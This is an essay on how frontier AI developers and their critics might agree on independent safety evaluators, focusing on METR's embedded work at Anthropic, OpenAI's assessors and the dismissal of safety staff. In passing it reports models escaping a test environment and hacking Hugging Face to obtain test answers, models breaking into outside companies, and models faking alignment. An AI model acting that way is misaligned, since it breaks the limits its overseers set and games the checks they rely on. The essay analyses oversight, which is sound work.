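# Choosing safety arbiters that both AI developers and their critics will trust

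## Why a trusted arbiter is hard to choose

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now let outsiders judge parts of their safety work. Some are evaluators, who test a developer's models or practices and report what they find. Others are auditors, who check a company's claims against a stated standard, or board members whose role is to protect safety. All of them are arbiters, meaning people or bodies whose judgement on a safety question opposed sides ought to be able to accept. In AI, the sides are far apart. Some critics think the available evaluators are too close to the companies, and others think they are too close to the movement that warns of AI catastrophe.

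The choice became urgent in September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Few people expected Washington to act soon, and the White House wanted the industry to police itself. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) described a race to decide who the accepted outside evaluators would be. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluation groups were too closely tied to the top companies. One official complained that the companies "haven't agreed on anything".

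One of the stranger candidates came from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI. He suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Musk had set out a fuller version in July, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Under that version, competitors would get a week or two of early access to each new model, and the government would step in only if a company failed to address a known security problem. Musk doubted that officials who were not building frontier models could tell which ones were fit for release.

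Musk has a point about expertise, since rivals know what to look for. But a rival gains from every week a competitor's model spends in review, and each reviewer knows that the same competitors will review its own next model. That could make reviewers spiteful or lenient, and the public would have trouble telling which. Secrecy is another obstacle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not show one another unreleased models, and xAI is not a member.

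A former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake. Carmack earned his reputation among engineers independently of the big AI companies and the safety movement, but he founded an AI start-up, Keen Technologies, in 2022. He also could not review a large company's records alone, so he would need a staff, which someone would have to choose.

### What an arbiter is for

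*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies cannot replace an arbiter just by publishing their evidence for everyone to judge, because many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to assess. A full account of how a safeguard fails would help people trying to get around it, and most readers could not interpret a training log.

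AI companies choose what the public sees about their models. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

The incidents of that summer support this point. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. As a remedy, they endorse the FRONTIER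 Act, a bill in Congress that would have the government license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess developers' safety frameworks. Even with such a law, outsiders would not see the evidence themselves and would still have to decide whose word to trust.

Why a trusted arbiter is hard to choose depends on the arbiter's job. The simplest job is measurement, such as finding out how often a model can break into a computer system. This takes good experimenters, and their opinions matter less than they might seem to because a second team with the same access can repeat the test. The tests are as much of a problem as the testers. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary with the prompt.

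An auditor checks claims against a standard. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An auditor needs to be patient with records and able to notice what is missing from them. An audit also needs a standard, and whoever writes it decides much of the result in advance.

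Suppose an evaluator reports that a safeguard is inadequate and the developer insists that it is adequate. The arbiter does not need to be an expert, because they can hear experts from both sides, but both sides must have accepted the arbiter beforehand.

Arbiters who can veto a release need far more than technical skill. They weigh risks against benefits for everybody, and people will want to know who gave them that power and who can take it away.

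Arguments about arbiters often go wrong because people have different jobs in mind. An evaluator's belief that AI may well end in disaster matters little if the job is to count successful break-ins, but a great deal if the evaluator holds a veto. Actual proposals tend to combine jobs. Amodei, for example, wants evaluators with employee-like access to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the process of training them. His proposal gives one team both measuring and checking, but no power to stop anything.

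### Who the critics are

The developers are easy to name. Their critics are scattered, and they want different things from an arbiter.

Some critics are researchers and campaigners who fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. They want an arbiter who will take the risk of catastrophe seriously before one has happened. A few reject the usual arrangement, in which an evaluator looks for danger. They think the burden belongs to the developer, which should prove its system safe before going any further.

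People who work on present harms care about other evidence. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects to general benchmarks and wants tests for the particular ways people use AI, much as regulators judge a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient. The journalist Karl Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press's interest in doomsday misdirects attention from a deadlier problem, regulators that no longer function. Such critics may accept that an expert on runaway AI is honest but still think the expertise is in the wrong subject.

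The Trump administration adds a third kind of distrust, aimed at effective altruism, a philosophical movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Part of the movement later turned to AI out of concern for future generations. Funders linked to it have paid for AI safety work for years, as Scribner (2026) recounts in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, and many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

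Officials who want American AI to advance as fast as possible see a lobby in that history. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, obtained a memo that circulated in the White House in September. In it, a Trump political adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the network's builders. Amodei denies being a member. The hostility extends beyond Republicans. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told the same reporters that the movement's beliefs are crazy and dangerous.

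People who disagree this much can still oppose the same company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risk, said in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had joined a coalition. Six days later, in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that the Center had led the effort and reported more than 1,000 signers.

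The signatories are a strange mix. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against a family of futurist ideologies that, in Torres's account, includes effective altruism, also signed, as did Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild. Another signatory is Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) places him in the accelerationist movement e/acc, whose followers want AI development to go faster. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, signed too.

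They could all sign because the wording was broad enough to fit their different views. Someone who wants stricter laws and someone who wants none can both complain that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement doesn't propose an evaluator, and it is hard to think of one whom Soares, Torres and Verdon would all accept. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, also signed, so Anthropic would have grounds to object to him as its auditor, however good his work.

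Nobody can consent to an arbiter on the critics' behalf, which is a deeper problem than disagreement. A company can sign a contract that names its arbiter, but the critics have no elected leader or common body, and the Center for AI Safety cannot bind the people who signed its statement. If the Center and Anthropic agreed on an evaluator, the campaigners at PauseAI could still reject the choice, and so could Sacks. Whoever picks a person to speak for "the critics" therefore largely decides which arbiter is chosen. The most one can look for is acceptance after the fact, when critics use an arbiter's findings and argue with them on the merits, including the findings they dislike.

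### Capture

Scholars of regulation have long studied the charge that an evaluator is too close to the companies. They call it capture, meaning that an overseer comes to serve, or to think like, those it oversees. Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described American agencies that started out as crusaders and came to protect their industries. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave an economic explanation. An industry has a lot at stake in each decision and organises accordingly, while each member of the public loses too little to pay attention. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, set a stricter test for capture than most accusers do. It requires evidence that the industry worked to turn policy away from the public interest, which a lenient decision alone does not provide.

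Money is a familiar source of bias. An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy, and the developer can shop around for a more agreeable auditor. Brundage and colleagues want new ways of paying auditors, and standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping around.

Capture can also be social, with no money involved. In a chapter on the 2008 financial crisis in the Carpenter and Moss volume, James Kwak argued that regulators tend to favor people they see as members of their own group, people they look up to, or people they know. In AI, evaluators and developers are often former colleagues, and some will work together again.

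Intellectual capture occurs when an overseer adopts the company's idea of what the question is. It is harder to spot because the overseer may be independent in every other respect. Curi reports that some of today's evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models. An evaluator who inherits those methods may carefully measure what was useful for marketing.

The last route is control of information. Wendy Wagner, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), showed how companies can swamp an agency with more material than it can process. An AI developer can do the same and also withhold information. A report hundreds of pages long, whose contents the company chooses, allows both. An evaluator working inside the company can ask for what is missing, but only if they know it exists.

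The officials' complaint about effective altruism is really about partiality, a conviction that the evaluator already holds, rather than capture. Such an evaluator would be expected to show too much alarm, whereas a captured one would show too little. The remedies for these two problems can also conflict. Philanthropic money frees an evaluator from depending on the companies, but in AI safety a good deal of it comes from funders with ties to effective altruism, so a grant that addresses one group's concerns confirms another's suspicions.

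### Legitimacy

Even a wholly independent arbiter may be ignored if it lacks legitimacy. An arbiter has legitimacy when people accept its authority even if they dislike its decision. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two sources of legitimacy. People may accept an authority because those who must live with its decisions take part in making them, or because the decisions solve people's problems.

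There is evidence that procedure matters a lot. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their views of these authorities depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. This is encouraging for anyone designing a rule for choosing arbiters, but I would not rely on it too heavily. Chicago's police and courts already had authority that most residents took for granted, whereas a new AI evaluator starts with none.

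A new arbiter will be slow to earn trust through results, because success means that a disaster doesn't happen, and sceptics can reply that it never would have. The arbiter therefore has to earn trust through its procedure. But the evidence is confidential, and critics cannot watch the arbiter weigh documents they may not read. They can see only what is settled before the arbiter examines the evidence: who nominated the arbiter, who could object, who pays it, and who can dismiss it.

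### Expertise and distance

Freedman and Hadfield acknowledge that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies that build the models. They think, however, that groups such as METR and Apollo Research, along with cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of what independent verification would need. *Frontier AI Auditing* illustrates how small the field is. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all evaluators that might do the auditing, as well as Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, who both used to work at OpenAI. This is not scandalous, since these are the people who know the subject.

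Rules that put distance between auditors and companies make some of that knowledge outdated. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit work, in either direction. They define a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. By that definition, an engineer who waited a year after leaving a developer would start auditing just as the last models they had worked on stopped counting as frontier systems.

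The two main objections to evaluators apply to many of the same people. Critics of the companies would exclude anyone who has recently worked for a developer or holds its shares, and critics of effective altruism would exclude anyone who entered the field through the movement or its grants. Many of the movement's adherents went to work for developers, so one person can draw both objections. This has happened to individuals at METR, a nonprofit that says it takes no money from frontier developers. If everyone who drew an objection were excluded, the people left would mostly be contractors, accountants, academics from neighbouring fields and a few well-known programmers. They could learn the work, but for the first year or so they would learn much of it from the companies.

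## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do without human help and reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR researchers access much like an employee's. This makes METR an embedded evaluator, meaning that its staff work inside the developer and can see its internal systems and documents.

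### From informal pilots to formal reviews

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates* page, the team said in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took its current name that December.

METR had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people mistook those tests for audits. In 2024 it published a correction, which called the tests informal pilots and said METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. Its priority was the science of evaluation, which governments, companies or other outside groups could then apply. Staff particularly wanted to dispel the idea that METR was officially watching every lab and would tell the public if something alarming happened. They also thought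 developers' reluctance to give access was a bigger obstacle than any lack of capacity or skill at METR.

The work with Anthropic became more formal in 2025. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could lead to catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic showed the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts, and the reviewers asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews. One of these questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood each other about a training method that might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

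METR acknowledged that it had criticised a case Anthropic built, which is easier than building one independently, and that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith. It did not think its methods would hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Auditors exist largely to deal with that situation, so METR's modesty in 2024 was still warranted a year later.

METR's reviews got tougher in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, and wrote that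 they would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Anthropic had a lot of control over what METR published. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) were stricter, and allowed Anthropic to veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. A review written under a veto can be honest, but readers can't tell whether other reviews went unpublished.

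### The terms of October 2026

Anthropic gave up its veto in *An update on independent evaluators*, which it posted on 15 October 2026. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's models, incidents and practices.

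Anthropic kept the right to redact passages before publication, but only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR may say publicly that Anthropic redacted something, and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the contents. An unreasonable redaction would therefore embarrass Anthropic, which is about the most pressure a private evaluator can apply.

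The announcement also gives Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, which include expertise and independence. Expertise includes understanding how tests can mislead, for instance when a model fakes agreement with the aims of its training. To be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

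Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The company was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Accenture fits the independence criterion awkwardly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the lead role to Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In it, Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what they may see or how they should report. Anthropic pays Accenture for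 the evaluation, though it admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies are also business partners, and in December 2025 they set up a joint group to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but unlike METR, it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

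Nobody outside Anthropic and METR, including critics and government bodies, had a say in choosing METR. Amodei named it as an example of a suitable evaluator in his September essay, and Anthropic announced the arrangement a month later. METR could have refused, and either side can still end the arrangement. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but it could keep that pledge by using another organisation. If Anthropic did remove METR, METR's main recourse would be to say so publicly.

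### The assessment of November 2026

On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published the results of a long investigation at Anthropic into how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors could move faster than anyone can check.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included around fifteen interviews. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR said this was more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast,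 Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the evaluators worked from records and conversations and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They were very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

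Part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval excludes many sources of uncertainty, such as which models to include. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though it was also far from certain of this.

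The most useful result for judging the arrangement came from a companion piece. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, Brinsa reports, gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Someone who had read only the public report could not have compared these estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models at the time was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

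Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as the work of colleagues, went further in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. METR could still list the kinds of evidence it had seen and mark where a conclusion depended on them, but it admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

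The notice also states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, far more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The investigation began in August, so an older agreement may explain the difference. Either way, the best-known result of METR's time at Anthropic did not come out under the terms Anthropic had advertised.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded on X that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work. He defended the omissions by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. That is believable, and someone who wants AI development to slow down might welcome the secrecy. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any good evidence about how fast a lab is moving. The October categories already protect details of how models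 are built, and it will take a few more METR reports to show how broadly Anthropic interprets them.

METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew that check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. This is arguably worse than a redaction, because evaluators who have read a redacted passage can still tell readers whether it matters, while nobody outside the company learns the result of a cancelled check. The public knows about the cancellation only because METR disclosed it.

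The headline finding was also partly good news for Anthropic. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research, and METR's figure supported that. Anthropic was also two weeks from selling shares to the public, and investors tend to like a company whose products are improving twice as fast as before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". None of this suggests that METR bent its results, but it does make an alarming finding weaker proof of independence here than it would be in, say, a chemical plant inspection.

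### The case against METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), subtitled "No", is the fullest attack on the choice of METR. It appeared on 16 September, days after Amodei's essay and before any of these terms were public.

Gyges first objects to friendships between METR's staff and lab employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR's staff would fail the independence test that accountants have to pass, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

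American rules bar an auditor whose spouse or partner holds a senior finance job at the client, but they don't specifically ban auditors whose friends or former housemates work there. METR has admitted to social ties, a term that covers a wide range of relationships, and it hasn't said how many of its evaluators have them or how close those ties are.

Axios has also reported on ties by marriage. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the largest funder of AI safety work and now works at Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Cotra is married to Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR came from and was one of the first trustees of the trust that elects much of Anthropic's board. Cotra says that colleagues carried out the November assessment. Keeping a person off one project is easy, but it does less to limit informal conversations between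 colleagues.

METR usually handles a conflict of interest by disclosing it and bringing in a second person. One member of the November team had talked to Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This disclosure is better than most people would expect from a small nonprofit, but a reviewer from METR will not reassure a critic who thinks the whole organization is too friendly with Anthropic.

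Gyges also thinks METR is too small. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a few of them work on evaluations. The November figures are roughly consistent with this, with the equivalent of two and a half people studying a company of thousands. That was enough to answer one question seriously, but not to monitor everything Anthropic does, which is closer to what Amodei's essay promised. METR has the money to grow. In August 2026 it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

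METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter and sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money, and is right about the facts. METR confirms on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have given it access and tokens, and it used free tokens from Anthropic in the November assessment, mostly to analyse data. With $71 million in commitments, METR could weaken the objection by paying for at least some of its tokens or publishing what they would have cost, but it would still need a developer's permission to use a model in order to evaluate it.

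The argument about grants is harder to follow. Karnofsky's former organisation, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving, and its main funders were early investors in Anthropic. It gave ARC about $1.5 million in 2022, when METR was still part of ARC. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Several prominent METR employees used to have senior jobs at Coefficient.

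These links are real, but Gyges also suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, though he admits there is no proof. Even if all of it counts as Coefficient's, it equals only about a seventh of what METR raised in six months. METR could resolve more of these doubts by publishing any stakes its large donors hold in AI companies. The same history also contributes to the White House's complaint about effective altruism.

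Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, and METR's staff know it. Gyges calls this the least of the problems, but it looks more like the biggest, because METR cannot make Anthropic let it stay, whereas it could move out of Constellation, hire more people, pay for its tokens and turn down awkward grants. The November assessment gives some idea of how this works in practice. Anthropic could decline requests and dropped a check, and METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

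The essay's tone is harsher than its evidence justifies. Gyges accuses Amodei of a "malicious lie" in comparing METR to a bank regulator, and METR of complicity for failing to correct it. But METR had said plainly in 2024 that it did not provide oversight, and in November it told readers how much they were taking on trust. Its reviews of Anthropic's reports also show that its reviewers are willing to annoy their friends.

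Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and he credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would avoid the main weakness of METR's position, which is that the company can cancel the investigation halfway through.

### The comparison with bank examiners

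Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. Both have desks on site and daily contact with employees, but their legal positions are very different.

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. Regulators can also order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its executives. Gyges exaggerates a little in writing that they will send bank employees to prison, because only prosecutors and courts can do that. Still, a banker who hides records from an examiner takes a real risk, while an Anthropic employee who turns down a request from METR does not.

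Bank supervision is also funded differently. Banks pay for it through fees, which resembles the arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture, but the OCC sets the fees and a bank cannot withhold them because it dislikes a finding. Banks have sometimes been able to choose their supervisor, though. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, by switching its charter. Congress abolished that office three years later.

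METR can publish its findings, which is an advantage over bank examiners. Bank examination reports are confidential, and a bank isn't even allowed to reveal its own rating. The public relies on examiners to make banks fix the problems they find, but METR has no power to force changes and relies on readers to react. Redactions therefore hurt METR more than they would hurt an examiner, because publishing is most of what it can do.

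Legal powers and large numbers have not always been enough. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in what became known as the London Whale affair. Jessica Silver-Greenberg and Ben Protess reported in the New York Times that roughly 110 examiners worked inside the bank, but none sat in the office that made the trades. Six people at Anthropic are probably a larger presence relative to the company's size, but where they are allowed to look is likely to matter more than whether there are six or twelve of them.

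The record on capture is worse. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to work out why its supervisors had failed to act before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and described a culture in which people deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One staff member told him they had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job, a shorter period than the eleven weeks METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted.

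The New York Fed then hired specialists who were supposed to be more independent-minded. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to soften that finding, and she lost her job after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life released extracts. In them, supervisors discuss a Goldman deal that one of them considered legal but shady. After a meeting with the bank about the deal, an examiner worries that pushing too hard might discourage Goldman from telling the Fed about such deals.

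The New York Fed denied that it had fired Segarra for her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without a trial, so the recordings do not settle why she was fired. They are better evidence of the atmosphere at the Fed, whose supervisors had legal authority over Goldman but still behaved as though they needed its goodwill. METR has no such authority, and it has already said that it could lose access by speaking out. Segarra's case also shows that pressure may come from an examiner's own employer, which has a relationship to protect, and a METR evaluator with an unwelcome finding would first have to get METR to accept it.

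Regulators' standard remedy is rotation. The OCC generally moves the lead examiner at a large bank to another post after five years. If Beim's interviewee was right about the three weeks, five years is slow, but rotation at least means that a successor will look at the predecessor's work afresh.

Rotating evaluators would be hard at Anthropic. A replacement from METR would come from the same small office and know many of the same people. Moving evaluators between developers would help, and METR also works inside OpenAI. But Anthropic redacted the November assessment to keep its methods from other labs, and it would hardly welcome an evaluator who had spent a year reading its training data and was about to start at a rival. Bank examiners routinely move between competitors whose secrets they know, but federal law makes it a crime for them to leak what they learn. METR's staff are deterred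 only by their contracts and the risk to their reputations. Anthropic could rotate whole organisations instead, but it would then have to give METR's access to another evaluator, and the largest of the others it uses is Accenture.

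## The four assessors OpenAI chose

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic had given one team broad access, but OpenAI gave each organisation its own questions and the access OpenAI considered necessary to answer them.

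OpenAI had allowed outside investigations before. After its models hacked Hugging Face, it gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research six days to investigate, and was criticized for allowing METR too little time and access, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted from assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, wrote it. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the plan depends on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must state the assumptions, the uncertainties and any remaining risk. Assessors would check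 whether the evidence supports the case, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether training methods reward deception. They would also try to bypass the safeguards on finished models. OpenAI wanted several assessors to divide this work by expertise, and wanted developers to have time to fix problems before anyone published them.

This is a sensible way to organise an audit, but it starts from the claims the developer has chosen to make. If nobody at OpenAI has written a claim about some danger, all the assessors could miss it. Ahmad wrote that access should let them identify risks the company had missed, but they can do that only if they are allowed to look beyond the claims they are checking.

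### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Early reports said OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group, which OpenAI did not name. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on it too. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers.

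A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking a story, published on 1 September, about a new kind of model whose reasoning might be harder to monitor. They point out that the leak undermined their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for such models.

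Only Korbak connects his dismissal with METR. He says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with the group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his post: "Talking to METR was my job." Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she says the company let her access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

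OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several breaches of its rules on handling information. It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a public statement on 9 October in which OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

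Both sides could be largely right. The letter concedes that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation, so Korbak may have acted in good faith and still broken a rule that OpenAI had written badly or late. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to enforce confidentiality, because no company will open its records to evaluators if it cannot control who else sees them. But OpenAI has not said which rule anyone broke. Until it does, employees whose job is to talk to evaluators will have to guess how much they can say.

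The law gives them little help. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California protects employees who report to the government or inside their own company. He knew of no law protecting those who go to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

The episode also shows another way an evaluator can lose access. A developer that wants less scrutiny can keep the evaluator but dismiss the employee who was explaining things to it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to do this, but the effect on METR's next contact may be much the same as if it had.

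### The protocols and METR's share of the work

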